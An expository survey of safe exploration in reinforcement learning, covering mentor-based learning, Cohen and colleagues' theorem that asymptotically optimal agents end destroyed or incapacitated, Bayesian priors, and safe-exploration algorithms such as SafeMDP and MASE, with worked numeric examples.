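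Somebody often did write the rules and build the simulation, and Shah could reply that this person was a teacher. But "teacher" would then mean any source of knowledge, and Shah's claim would add nothing to the two-door argument. It would also lose the condition that the teacher already satisfies the constraint. For example, an engineer who has never driven a robot down a slope can still use the laws of motion to calculate that it will tip over.

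Shah was unsure how much the point mattered for long-term safety. He was more worried about AI systems that plot against people than about systems that don't know what people want them to avoid.

### What a teacher can do

A teacher might be able to act safely, to recognise danger, or to rescue a learner that has gone wrong. A driving instructor in a car with dual pedals has all three abilities, but each can occur alone, as three devices in the room with the stairwell show.

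| Teacher | Can act safely | Can recognise danger | Can rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| An old robot that always takes the top-row route, with no sensor for edges | Yes | No | No |
| A camera that sounds an alarm when a robot is about to go over the edge | No | Yes | No |
| A winch that hauls robots up from the foot of the stairs when someone presses a button | No | No | Yes |

The old robot meets Shah's condition that the teacher already satisfy the constraint. A learner that copies the old robot exactly will reach the charger without falling. But the learner can't find out by copying whether the shorter route along the middle row is also safe, and the old robot can't judge that either.

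A learner that stops at every alarm from the camera can try new routes without a single fall, provided the camera warns of every fall early enough for the learner to brake. The camera can do this without ever having driven to the charger, so a teacher doesn't have to be able to do the task safely, or at all, if it can spot a violation before it happens. The winch can make a fall a delay instead of a catastrophe, but it can't ensure zero violations by itself because it helps only after a fall.

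Some theorems require the mentor to do little more than act safely. In Kosoy's result, as Plaut and colleagues describe it, the agent can eventually do better than a mentor who takes only safe actions and has some chance, however small, of taking the best one. The mentor never has to warn the agent or rescue it, although the proof assumes a finite number of possible environments.

A good mentor does not protect an agent that rarely asks for help. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, agree that an agent that can learn only by trying actions directly is in a hopeless position, so they add a mentor who shows the right action on request. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that does not keep asking at a steady rate is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

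In the paper's construction, each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and the range is divided into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe, and knowing which one is safe there reveals nothing about the other sections. A wrong action carries only a tiny risk, but the agent never sees how risky its actions were, so it can't correct itself.

Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It learns the right action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest, so it takes the wrong action in around 450,000 rounds. If L is 1 here too, a wrong action causes a catastrophe one time in 40,000 on average. The agent's chance of getting through all the rounds without a catastrophe is then about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

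The result is less limiting in practice, because the agent can usually learn something about other situations from one answer. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also give an algorithm that avoids catastrophe while asking the mentor less and less often, when the mentor's behaviour follows a learnable pattern. Safety therefore depends on how widely each of the mentor's answers applies, as well as on whether the mentor is right.

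### Who taught the teacher?

Requiring a teacher for every safe learner need not create an endless chain of teachers, because the zero-violation requirement applies only to the learner in training. The teacher may have learned by making mistakes or by watching other people make them, just as people learned which mushrooms are poisonous partly because somebody ate them.

A group can learn this way with far fewer losses than the odds for a single explorer suggest. If robots take turns attempting the ten pairs of doors, and each radios back what it finds until it falls, every fall reveals which door in that pair is safe. The group therefore loses at most ten robots before one gets through, and all later robots can copy its route without a violation. A single robot with no reports might have had a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting through. The two-door argument still applies to the group, so in some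 arrangement of the doors it must expect to lose at least five robots.

The chain can also end with a robot that guessed correctly by luck. A robot that guesses right ten times in a row knows a safe route as surely as one that learned from ten losses, provided the doors stay as they are. But it may understand nothing about doors in general, in which case its advice is no use at an eleventh pair.

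When accidents depend partly on chance, even a long clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A mentor's 1,000 accident-free crossings of an icy bridge, like the 990 clean episodes with the vase, are compatible with a risk of around 0.3% each time. At that rate, a learner who copied the mentor perfectly for another 1,000 crossings would have about a 95% chance of at least one accident. Shah assumes a teacher who already satisfies the constraint, but an engineer would have to estimate whether the teacher does, and it is very hard to establish that a risk is zero by counting accidents.

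### Tasks that nobody has done safely

The second objection is harder to answer. People may want AI systems to do things that no human has done safely, or done at all, which leaves nobody to copy. Researchers who propose human teachers often limit their claims accordingly. For example, Frye and Feige (2019) intend *PARENTING*, a scheme modelled loosely on how people raise children, for near-future agents in environments where humans understand the dangers.

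The guarantee that Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove has a similar limit, because it compares the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe with the mentor's. If the mentor has a 50% chance of surviving the task, an agent that matches the mentor perfectly also has a 50% chance. If the mentor is practically certain to fail, any agent meets the standard. They therefore think that a high-stakes application should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better not to go ahead.

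That is a reasonable default, but it sometimes means giving up too early, because a teacher who can't do a task may still recognise its dangers. Nobody had landed on the Moon before Apollo 11, yet engineers could test the engines, rehearse the descent in simulators and work out which paths would end in a crash. This did not guarantee zero violations, since they could not rule out every danger, but the crew was far better off than a robot choosing between two identical doors.

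How far such knowledge applies depends on how closely the new task resembles the old ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that reusing the mentor's action in a slightly different situation lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two situations. If L is 0.01, an action borrowed from a situation 0.1 units away adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to the risk. At a distance of 100 units, the bound reaches 100% and no longer limits the risk. An agent can therefore go somewhat beyond what people have done, but can hardly attempt something wholly unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut conclude that when every situation is that far from familiar ones, the agent should always abstain, which in practice means leaving the task undone until somebody learns more about it.

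## The proof that exploring enough to become optimal ends in destruction or incapacity

Zero violations is such a strict standard that a designer might instead let the agent make mistakes, provided it eventually acts as well as possible. Cohen and colleagues proved that this is dangerous too. Under one fairly mild assumption about its true environment, an agent that is sure to become optimal in any environment will, with probability 1, end up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself.

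### Two versions of eventual optimality

Lattimore and Hutter (2011) defined strong and weak versions of the standard in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. They had in mind an agent that starts out knowing nothing and could learn to play chess, drive a car or mow a lawn. No such agent can act perfectly while it is still learning what works, so they asked only how well it does in the limit.

Cohen and colleagues apply the standard to every *computable* environment, one whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired accuracy. Such an environment need never restart, and its rules may change over time or depend on everything that has happened so far. In one of their examples, the agent answers "prime" or "composite" on each move and earns a point if the word correctly describes the move's number.

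Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The *value* of a policy is a weighted average of the rewards it can expect from now on, given the history so far. With the usual discounting,

V = (1 − γ) × E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where r₀ is the next reward. An agent that gets half a point on every move has a value of ½, and only maximal reward for ever gives a value of 1. V* is the value of the best possible policy from the same history.

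| Version | What must happen, with probability 1, in every computable environment |
|---|---|
| Strong asymptotic optimality | The gap V* − V shrinks to zero |
| Weak asymptotic optimality | The average of the gap over all moves so far shrinks to zero |

Suppose one slot machine pays one point with probability 2/3 and another with probability 1/3. An agent that plays the worse machine on moves 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the better one otherwise, meets the weak version, since it plays the worse machine only 20 times in its first million moves. It fails the strong version because the gap reopens before each of those moves. An agent that plays the worse machine with probability 1/t on move t meets both versions, although it never stops playing that machine altogether.

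V* is measured from the agent's current situation, so the gap is zero for the robot at the foot of the stairs, and the robot counts as optimal. Lattimore and Hutter noticed that even an agent that deliberately entered an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal. They thought this was probably unavoidable for learning algorithms in environments with traps. An agent can therefore meet the standard even after terrible mistakes, but the standard is still difficult because it covers so many environments.

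### Why the agent has to try everything

The proof assumes that the true environment has *no heaven*, meaning that no sequence of actions has a value that approaches 1. This excludes worlds in which the agent can secure near-maximal rewards forever, but it allows maximal rewards from time to time, even infinitely often. With γ = 0.99, for example, a run of 100 maximal rewards followed by nothing has a value of only 0.63. If people decided to give an agent near-maximal rewards forever, and the agent could recognise this, it could stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues remark that stopping would basically amount to freezing its policy.

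Suppose a worn plank lies across the cleaning robot's stairwell. The robot earns half a point per move for cleaning on either side. Each crossing takes one move, earns nothing, and has a 1% chance that the plank breaks and the fall destroys the robot. After nine crossings that gained it nothing, a sensible robot would stay where it is.

An asymptotically optimal robot cannot. Imagine a second environment, Heaven-10, that is identical to the true one until the robot starts its tenth crossing. From then on, the plank holds and every move earns a full point.

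1. After nine crossings, the robot's history is equally likely in both environments, so nothing it has seen tells them apart.
2. If it never crosses again, it will go on seeing the same things in both, and so behave the same way in both.
3. In Heaven-10 its value is then at most ½, while V* is 1 whenever it stands beside the plank. If it keeps coming back to the plank, a gap of at least ½ keeps coming back too.
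4. The robot is therefore not asymptotically optimal in Heaven-10. But a program can easily simulate Heaven-10 by counting crossings, so this is one of the environments in which the robot has to become optimal.

The robot must therefore cross a tenth time, unless it stops coming near the plank. If it survives and finds no heaven, Heaven-11 requires an eleventh crossing, and so on without end.

Cohen and colleagues call the general result the *Try Everything Lemma*. It applies to any kind of situation that keeps recurring and that a program can recognise. From such situations, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out any given computable policy for any given number m of consecutive moves, and will do so infinitely often. The proof starts with one move and adds one at a time. If the agent completes the first m − 1 moves infinitely often, it is infinitely often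 one move short of a possible heaven, and the argument about the plank applies to that last move.

Under the No Heaven assumption, the agent's value in the true environment stays clearly below 1. An agent whose value was already close to 1 would lose almost nothing by ignoring Heaven-10.

A guarantee for every environment has to cover absurd ones like Heaven-10, even if the robot puts the chance at one in a trillion. One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He didn't think it likely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something huge. He realised, without yet knowing the term, that he could never be asymptotically optimal.

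Lattimore and Hutter had already used a similar construction to show that no deterministic agent can be strongly asymptotically optimal, at least with any computable discounting. In their example, going up earns half a point and going down earns nothing. They then altered the world so that going down for long enough would lead to a full point on every later move. Once a deterministic agent stops exploring, it can fail to detect such a change.

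### From trying everything to destruction

An *event* is anything that might happen in the agent's history. It is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable kind of situation keeps recurring from which following a fixed policy for k moves would bring the event about with probability at least ε, where k and ε are fixed. Otherwise, the event eventually becomes *inaccessible*. The main theorem, Theorem 1, is that if the true environment has no heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

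If the event stays accessible, the agent carries out the relevant policy infinitely often, by the lemma. Each separate attempt multiplies the chance that the event has not yet happened by at most 1 − ε, so after n attempts this chance is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. On the plank, ε is 1% and the robot never stops crossing, so its chance of survival goes to zero. That chance falls below one half at the 69th crossing and is about 0.7% after 500 crossings and 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

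The proof holds whether or not the event is bad, so it also applies to breaking a vase or any other violation a designer has ruled out. In a world without a heaven, a strongly optimal agent will therefore eventually commit every violation that stays accessible. It can satisfy the zero-violation requirement only if the violations become inaccessible before it commits any.

If the event is the agent's destruction, the other possible outcome is that destruction becomes inaccessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent *incapacitated*. They admit that the word wouldn't suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. But a person or an autopilot that had lost every opportunity to destroy itself would have lost many other abilities too. They point out that mental hospitals treat even pens as dangerous.

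Shah, in his summary of the paper, took this second outcome to mean that destroying the agent had become physically impossible. He thought that unlikely, so he expected destruction. But the definition is weaker than that, and an agent can count as "incapacitated" without losing any abilities if its world gets safer fast enough. Suppose someone repairs the plank after every crossing, so that the risk halves each time, from 1% to 0.5% and so on. If the plank is the only danger, the robot can keep crossing forever with a 98% chance of survival. The risk of a crossing eventually falls below any fixed ε, so destruction counts as inaccessible.

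Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all future rewards are zero, or that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes. But an agent might arrange for a copy of itself to run on another machine, after which the original receives only blank observations and no reward. On some theories of personal identity, that agent has survived. The theorem covers every event, so the paper doesn't have to settle such cases. For readers who doubt that a formal definition is possible, Cohen and colleagues suggest defining an agent as destroyed if a particular person at a computer terminal, shown its history and asked whether it seems to have been destroyed, would answer yes with a probability above 90%.

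### Agents that meet the weak version

For weakly asymptotically optimal agents, Theorem 2 gives a slightly weaker conclusion: an event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible. An event is regularly accessible if the opportunities for it make up a share of all moves that stays above zero in the long run. A plank that the robot passes every hundredth move meets this condition. If a gate blocks the plank except on moves 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, there are only 19 opportunities in the first million moves, and their share shrinks to zero. A weakly optimal robot can ignore these opportunities, because a gap from optimal performance that appears so rarely averages out to zero, but a strongly optimal robot still has to cross infinitely often.

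A simple exploration rule may not achieve that. If a robot makes a random move with probability 1/t on move t, it makes infinitely many random moves. But the expected number while the gate is open is only ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1, and there is a 29% chance that it makes none then. Researchers therefore needed more elaborate agents for general environments, and Cohen and colleagues discuss three of them.

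*Thompson sampling* draws one environment at random from the agent's current beliefs, acts for a while as if that environment were the true one, and then draws again. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016), Leike, Lattimore and colleagues let each stretch last one effective horizon, which is long enough to cover nearly all of the discounted future. With γ = 0.99, covering 99% of it takes 459 moves. The agent always gives the true environment some probability, so it keeps drawing that environment and learns how much reward the best policy there earns. If the agent draws a false environment in which it could earn even more, it tries to earn that reward and finds out that it can't. If the false environment has a heaven beyond the plank, the agent tests this by crossing again. Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap shrinks to zero, and Cohen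 and colleagues class the agent as weakly asymptotically optimal.

*BayesExp*, which is also weakly optimal, explores whenever its expected *information gain* exceeds a threshold that falls over time. Information gain is the amount by which the agent's beliefs change. While exploring, the agent follows whichever policy it expects to change its beliefs most.

*Inq*, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, meets the strong version, provided that it does not become more and more far-sighted over time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, let it consider "expeditions" of every length m. For an expedition that began k moves ago, it takes the next step with probability

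min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η × expected information gain}

where η is a constant that sets how inquisitive it is. It takes a one-step expedition with probability at most 1/2, and each step of a two-step expedition with probability at most 1/12. It never commits itself to finishing an expedition, because an agent that had to complete long ones would see its value plummet again and again.

Inq starts with only a finite amount to learn, so its chance of exploring on a given move goes to zero. The lemma shows that Inq nevertheless keeps exploring forever, so it does not become safe. This is possible because a probability can shrink to zero slowly enough for exploration to continue, as with the 1/t rule. According to Cohen and colleagues, all three agents end up destroyed or incapacitated, even in an environment that has a heaven.

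### Low regret and traps

Researchers already knew that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that have them. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement because it ignores what the agent has already lost, so Cohen and colleagues consider their result more substantial. A designer who requires only eventual optimality instead of low regret still doesn't get a safe agent.

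Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling becomes optimal in the long run without any assumption about traps, but to prove that it has low regret they had to assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. They call that assumption unavoidable. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that without it, regret can grow in proportion to time even for the optimal policy, because discounting makes the policy short-sighted. For example, suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 can get either a full point on each of the next 100 moves and nothing afterwards, or half a point on every move for ever. The first option has a value of 0.63 and the second 0.5, so the optimal agent chooses the trap even with full knowledge of the outcome. After 10,000 moves it has 100 points and could have had 5,000. More careful exploration can't prevent this loss, because it comes from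 the discounting.

### Would a Bayesian agent be safer?

In a comment on Cohen's online announcement, *Curiosity killed the cat and the asymptotically optimal*, Wei Dai asked why the paper didn't recommend Bayes-optimality instead. A *Bayes-optimal* agent picks the policy with the highest expected value given its prior and its observations. The best-known example is AIXI, a theoretical agent Hutter proposed in 2000, whose prior covers all computable environments. Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal, but Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that it eventually stops exploring. Cohen and colleagues think that stopping seems reasonable, given their result.

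They illustrate this with an agent that has γ = 0.9 and two actions. The familiar action always gives a reward of ½. The other gives 0 before some unknown move i and 1 from that move on, or else gives 0 forever. The prior assigns probability ½ to the reward staying 0 forever and 1/(2(i + 1)(i + 2)) to each switching time i, which is ¼ for move 0 and 1/12 for move 1.

Trying the unfamiliar action once at move 0 is worthwhile. With probability ¼ it pays at once and for ever, which gives a value of 1. Otherwise the agent loses one reward and goes back to the familiar action, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The expected value is

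0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.45 = 0.5875

compared with 0.5 for never exploring.

Now suppose that the agent tries the unfamiliar action at move 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every switching time up to 100 and raises the probability of "for ever" to 102/103. Even if any later switch had already happened by the next attempt, another try would be worth at most

(102/103) × 0.45 + (1/103) × 1 ≈ 0.455

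This is less than 0.5, so the agent never tries the action again. By the same arithmetic, a failure as early as move 9 would end exploration. If the action starts to give reward at move 1,000, the agent will from then on earn half a point less per move than it could. An agent that can stop exploring in this way is therefore not asymptotically optimal.

In this example, the agent loses only half a point if it tries the action and fails. If a failed try destroyed the agent instead, trying the action at move 0 would be worth only 0.25. Waiting wouldn't help, because the chance that the action has started to give reward stays below ½. The Bayes-optimal agent would therefore never try it. So Wei Dai's suggestion avoids the theorem, and in this case the agent survives.

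Cohen replied that how much a Bayesian agent explores or learns "all depends on its prior". Such an agent balances learning and safety better than an asymptotically optimal agent does, but nothing ensures that the balance is right. He added that almost every policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior over all computable environments, and that the simplest version of guidance by a parent would have a Bayes-optimal agent as the learner anyway.

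In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed that a bad prior can make AIXI follow any computable policy, even standing still in a corner or crossing the plank on every move. Their "dogmatic" prior gives a very large weight to an environment in which everything is normal while the agent keeps to the policy, and every reward is zero forever after it deviates. As long as the agent conforms, it never observes any evidence against this belief. If the belief outweighs the alternatives by 100 to 1, deviating has an expected value of at most 1/101, so the agent conforms whenever it expects conforming to yield more than 0.01. For an agent with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is the only optimal one under some such prior.

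These priors are artificial, and a designer is unlikely to choose one on purpose, but they show that Bayes-optimality alone does not guarantee safety. The usual remedy for a bad prior is to make the agent explore more. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still recommends adding an exploration method such as Thompson sampling to AIXI. But the destruction theorem applies to Thompson sampling, so this remedy brings back the danger that Wei Dai's suggestion avoided.

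### Worlds that nobody believes in

Another commenter argued that the theorem is about an agent that must do well in any possible universe, including those where the laws of physics change tomorrow. He said he knows they won't change in real life, so he can get optimal results without exploring exhaustively. He tries new foods and meets new people, but he generally has a good idea of what to expect.

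Cohen agreed that an optimal policy exists for the true environment and that one could follow it. He said only that people are "pretty sure" the laws of physics won't change. He thought that under more realistic kinds of uncertainty, one must still choose between being destroyed and giving up knowledge, and perhaps good policies too. He compared the safe option to slowing down some areas of science for fear that a discovery might make civilisation easy to destroy.

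The commenter's point is a strong objection to the proof, because Heaven-10 is a world whose laws change without warning, on the tenth crossing. An agent that may rule out such worlds has no reason to keep crossing forever, so the lemma fails. Cohen's reply is right about exploration in general, but his theorem no longer supports it. The two doors example supports it better, since not knowing which door leads to a shaft is an ordinary kind of ignorance. However, that example supports only a serious risk of destruction, not the near certainty in the theorem's conclusion.

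### Finite lifetimes and smaller sets of worlds

The theorem concerns the limit of infinite time and doesn't determine when the destruction happens. Suppose the robot is always beside the plank and crosses with probability 1/t on move t. It will keep crossing until it falls, which is certain to happen eventually. But its chance of surviving the first million moves is about 87%, and this doesn't drop to one half until about 7 × 10²⁹ moves. At one move per second, that is more than a trillion times the age of the universe. If the robot crossed on every move, its chance of survival would drop to one half in just over a minute. The danger from an asymptotically optimal agent over a working life of ten years therefore depends on how fast it explores and how many dangers there are, neither of which the theorem specifies.

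Lattimore and Hutter had already remarked that people usually care about behaviour sooner than asymptotic results describe it. An agent with a fixed lifetime also doesn't need to keep trying everything. With ten moves left, a crossing that might lead to a full point per move could gain at most five points more than cleaning, and a designer can weigh that against the 1% risk.

Cohen and colleagues state the other limit themselves, writing that their results apply to any agent that "cannot exclude a priori any computable environment". They chose this broad class of environments to understand advanced agents in the real world, which is not a small grid with a fixed list of states. If the results held only for such grids, they say, one could expect the difficulty to go away in practice as AI advances, as with self-driving car crashes.

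But an agent can know a lot about its environment without knowing it exactly. If the robot knew that every crossing earns the same amount, it would need only one crossing to learn the best policy, at a total risk of 1%. If it knew only that the average was constant, with random variation between crossings, it would have to keep crossing forever to be certain of the best policy, but could be nearly certain after a limited number of tries. The danger therefore comes from requiring certainty in all of a very broad set of possible worlds, and either narrowing the set or accepting less certainty can greatly reduce it.

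It is less clear what guarantee should replace asymptotic optimality. A commenter asked Cohen how to weaken the standard without falling back on maximising expected value under some prior. Cohen said there wasn't really a good answer, and could suggest only his own theorem about Mentee, an agent that learns to do at least as well as a mentor. The commenter then proposed comparing the agent with the best strategy in a limited class, which would exclude any strategy that could be perfect by luck. He couldn't find a natural class like this, since even the class of fast algorithms includes some that pick the best answer by luck. Shah proposed that an agent explore only where it is confident of doing no lasting harm. This drops the requirement to try everything, but it relies on the agent being right about which worlds it can rule out.

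## Exploring only where a trusted model predicts no lasting harm

Shah used food to illustrate his proposal. He often tries dishes without knowing how much he will like them, but he is quite confident that they won't poison and kill him. An agent could explore in the same way if it had a model of its surroundings that it could reasonably trust. Shah thought this was so unlike what reinforcement learning researchers usually call exploration that "model-based exploration" might be a better name.

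The restaurant example is a good reply to the two-door argument. At the doors, one unknown fact decides where both the charger and the shaft are, so the robot can't learn about reward without risking a fall. In a restaurant, reward and danger are separate questions, because a diner who has no idea how a dish tastes can still know that restaurants rarely poison people. The destruction theorem doesn't apply either, because the diner is willing to rule out far-fetched worlds in which the tenth toadstool brings endless reward.

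The agent must be uncertain about the reward, since otherwise it has nothing to learn. It must also be justifiably confident that exploring will do no permanent harm. The more often it explores, the more confident it must be. Someone who eats a new dish every day for 50 years tries 18,250 of them. If each has a one in a million chance of being deadly, the total risk of death is 1.8%. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the diner can be 99.99% sure that each dish is safe, but the total risk is 84%.

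### Keeping a way back

Moldovan and Abbeel make the idea precise by asking whether the agent could return home. Suppose someone recalls an exploring robot at a random moment. Its exploration policy is safe at level 0.98 if some return policy would then bring it home with at least 98% probability. This probability is an average over possible environments, weighted by the probability the robot assigns to each one.

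The same return policy has to work whichever environment the robot is in, because the robot isn't told. Suppose the robot knows that a cellar has a way out on either the left or the right, but not which, and that a wrong turn would trap it. The robot shouldn't go down, even though a way back exists in both cases.

The robot must also consider each possible environment separately instead of averaging them. For example, a door might be either permanently locked or permanently unlocked, with equal probability. Averaging the two gives a door that opens on half of all pushes, so a robot that planned with the average would calculate a 99.9% chance of getting through within ten pushes, when the real chance is 50%.

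Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a safe policy exists is NP-hard, so probably no algorithm can do it quickly in every case. They therefore calculate a cautious lower bound on the chance of returning, which can overstate the risk of being stranded. In one of their small grids, the real risk was 20% and their estimate was 40%.

They tested the method on a simulated Mars rover, which explored an area of two square kilometres for 15,000 steps. It could drive down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get trapped in craters. The table shows how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy.

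| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |

The rover without a safety requirement learned the least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that planned with the average environment did just as badly, even at a safety level of 0.98. Caution can therefore help an agent explore where there are traps. But a safety level of 1.0 was impossible on this terrain, and the rover that learned the most was allowed a 30% risk of not getting home. The rover's prior came from orbital measurements of the same terrain, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when the prior is badly wrong.

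### Widening a safe set

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) presents SafeMDP, an algorithm that starts from a set of places the agent knows to be safe and adds to it. Safety requires a measurable quantity, such as the thickness of ice, to stay above a threshold. The agent doesn't know this quantity in advance, but it knows the quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance.

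Suppose a robot stands on a frozen pond and needs ice at least 10 cm thick. The thickness changes by at most L = 2 cm per metre. The robot measures 15 cm at square A, with an error of at most 1 cm, so the ice there is at least 14 cm thick. At d metres from A, the ice is therefore at least 14 − 2d cm thick.

| Square | Distance from A | Guaranteed thickness | Passes the 10 cm test? |
|---|---|---|---|
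| A | 0 m | 14 cm | Yes |
| B | 1 m | 12 cm | Yes |
| C | 2 m | 10 cm | Yes |
| D | 3 m | 8 cm | No |

A new square must also be one move from the existing safe set and have a safe route back to it. B therefore joins the set in this round, and C can't join until the next. If B lay at the foot of a bank too steep for the robot to climb, the algorithm would exclude it no matter how thick the ice was.

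The robot now drives to B and finds that the ice there is at least 14 cm thick too. D is only two metres from B, so the guaranteed thickness of the ice at D rises to 10 cm, which passes the test. The robot has learned that D will hold it without having stood there. SafeMDP looks for squares like B, where a good reading could enlarge the safe set, and sends the robot to the one where the ice thickness is most uncertain.

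The algorithm gets its bounds from a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that predicts an unknown function from nearby measurements and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with a probability the designer chooses, the agent never visits an unsafe state in the whole run. It also finds everything it can safely reach, up to a chosen accuracy, after a finite number of measurements. The proof assumes that the agent knows L, has a suitable limit on how irregular the safety function can be, and knows exactly where each move leads. The agent never explores places it can reach only by crossing a danger zone, so the robot will never reach a patch of thick ice surrounded by thin ice.

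In a simulation of a smaller piece of the same Martian terrain, 120 by 70 metres, SafeMDP explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 rounds without attempting an unsafe move. Agents that followed only some of its rules did much worse. One avoided steep slopes but didn't check that it could get back, and it soon got stuck. Another checked that it could get back but ignored the slopes, and it eventually attempted an unsafe move at the crater's edge. A third followed both rules but didn't look for squares that could enlarge the safe set. It stayed safe but explored only a small part of the area.

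The simulation didn't follow the theorem closely. For a 5% risk of failure, the theorem's formula for the uncertainty margin contains a factor of about 8,000 at the first measurement. Turchetta and colleagues replaced the whole formula with the number 2, because the full margin makes the agent very conservative. Using 2 limits the risk in each round but not over the whole run. They say Moldovan and Abbeel did the same. They also tuned the model's settings and didn't use L to decide which moves were safe. The result is encouraging, but it came from one simulated landscape.

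Turchetta and colleagues mention that researchers had already used a related method to tune the controller of a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. In that problem the engineer can try any setting at any time, so the method doesn't have to check for a route back. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (2025) covers systems whose movements are partly random, which SafeMDP excludes.

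### Starting from a safe policy

An agent can also start from a safe way of behaving. In *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021) assume that the agent knows a *strictly safe* policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit, and knows that cost. It doesn't know the rewards, the costs of other policies or which states its actions lead to.

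In the room with the stairwell, a robot that made 5% of its moves at random had about 0.014 expected falls per trip along the top row, so that route is strictly safe if the limit is 0.02. The algorithm repeats the route until even a pessimistic estimate of its expected falls drops below 0.017, halfway between the two figures. After that, it considers every policy whose pessimistic estimate is within the limit and picks the one with the highest optimistic estimate of reward. Estimating reward optimistically makes the robot try new things, and it stays within the limit because it estimates falls pessimistically.

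Liu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses meets the limit, while its total regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. As with Huang, Yang and Liang, "zero violation" means that the expected cost stays within the limit, so the robot may still fall in some episodes. Because each episode starts afresh, someone must then carry the robot back upstairs.

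The paper's main text has proofs but no experiments, and the constants in the proofs are extremely conservative. For this small room and a 5% risk of failure, the robot would have to repeat the top-row route more than three trillion times before trying anything else. At one move per second, that would take over 800,000 years. Engineers could use narrower margins, but the proof would no longer apply.

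If the agent knows only that a strictly safe policy exists and how far below the limit that policy stays, a second algorithm keeps the total violation below a constant, however long training lasts. But in computing that total, Liu and colleagues let episodes below the limit cancel out episodes above it. If a robot touches a vase ten more times than its limit allows in each of three episodes, and ten fewer in each of the next three, its total violation is zero.

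Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, don't allow this canceling, since avoiding a collision today doesn't repair yesterday's crash. They count only the excesses, so this robot would score 30. They also let the rewards change arbitrarily between episodes, as if an opponent had picked them, but the costs follow a fixed distribution. Their guarantees depend on what the agent knows.

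| What the agent has to start with | Guarantee, with high probability |
|---|---|
| Only the assurance that some policy meets the limit | Total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes |
| The assurance that a strictly safe policy exists | Total excess stays below a constant |
| A strictly safe policy and its cost | No episode's expected cost exceeds the limit |

To get the last guarantee, Stradi and colleagues mix the safe policy with a new one that explores more. Suppose the limit is 25 touches of the vase per episode, the safe policy averages 5, and the new policy might average as many as 65. The agent can use the new policy with probability ⅓, because ⅔ × 5 + ⅓ × 65 = 25. If the safe policy averaged 24, the agent could use the new one only about once in 41 episodes. Stradi and colleagues prove that any algorithm that keeps violations low must depend in this way on the margin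 between the safe policy's average and the limit.

They consider their assumption realistic because many applications have a "do-nothing" policy that violates no constraint. The assumption holds for an advertising system that can decline to bid, but not for an aircraft in flight. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) continues work on the same setting and aims for lower regret.

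### A limit at every step

Limiting the average safety cost over episodes is too weak a standard for a Mars rover that one bad step can destroy. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2023) therefore requires the safety cost of every step to stay below a threshold, both during and after training. The threshold may change from step to step, and the agent learns each threshold only when it reaches that step. The paper calls this the *generalised safe exploration problem*.

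The changing threshold lets them include other kinds of limit. If an agent may incur a total cost of 20 per episode and has already incurred 18, the threshold for the next step is 2 (ignoring discounting). They prove that they can convert three common formulations this way. Limits on expected cost aren't among the three, so the "generalised" problem doesn't include the one Liu and colleagues solved.

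The MASE algorithm estimates the cost of each available action, with a margin of error that should cover the true cost with high probability. It allows an action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would allow an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 ± 0.1 but not one with an estimated cost of 0.3 ± 0.25, because the true cost could be as high as 0.55.

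When no action passes the safety test, MASE makes an emergency stop, which ends the episode and returns the agent to its starting state before any violation occurs. The agent also receives a penalty for the move that led to the stop. The penalty is inversely proportional to the smallest margin of error among the available actions, so it is smaller when the agent knows little and the stop may have been unnecessary. The agent recalculates its stored penalties as its estimates improve.

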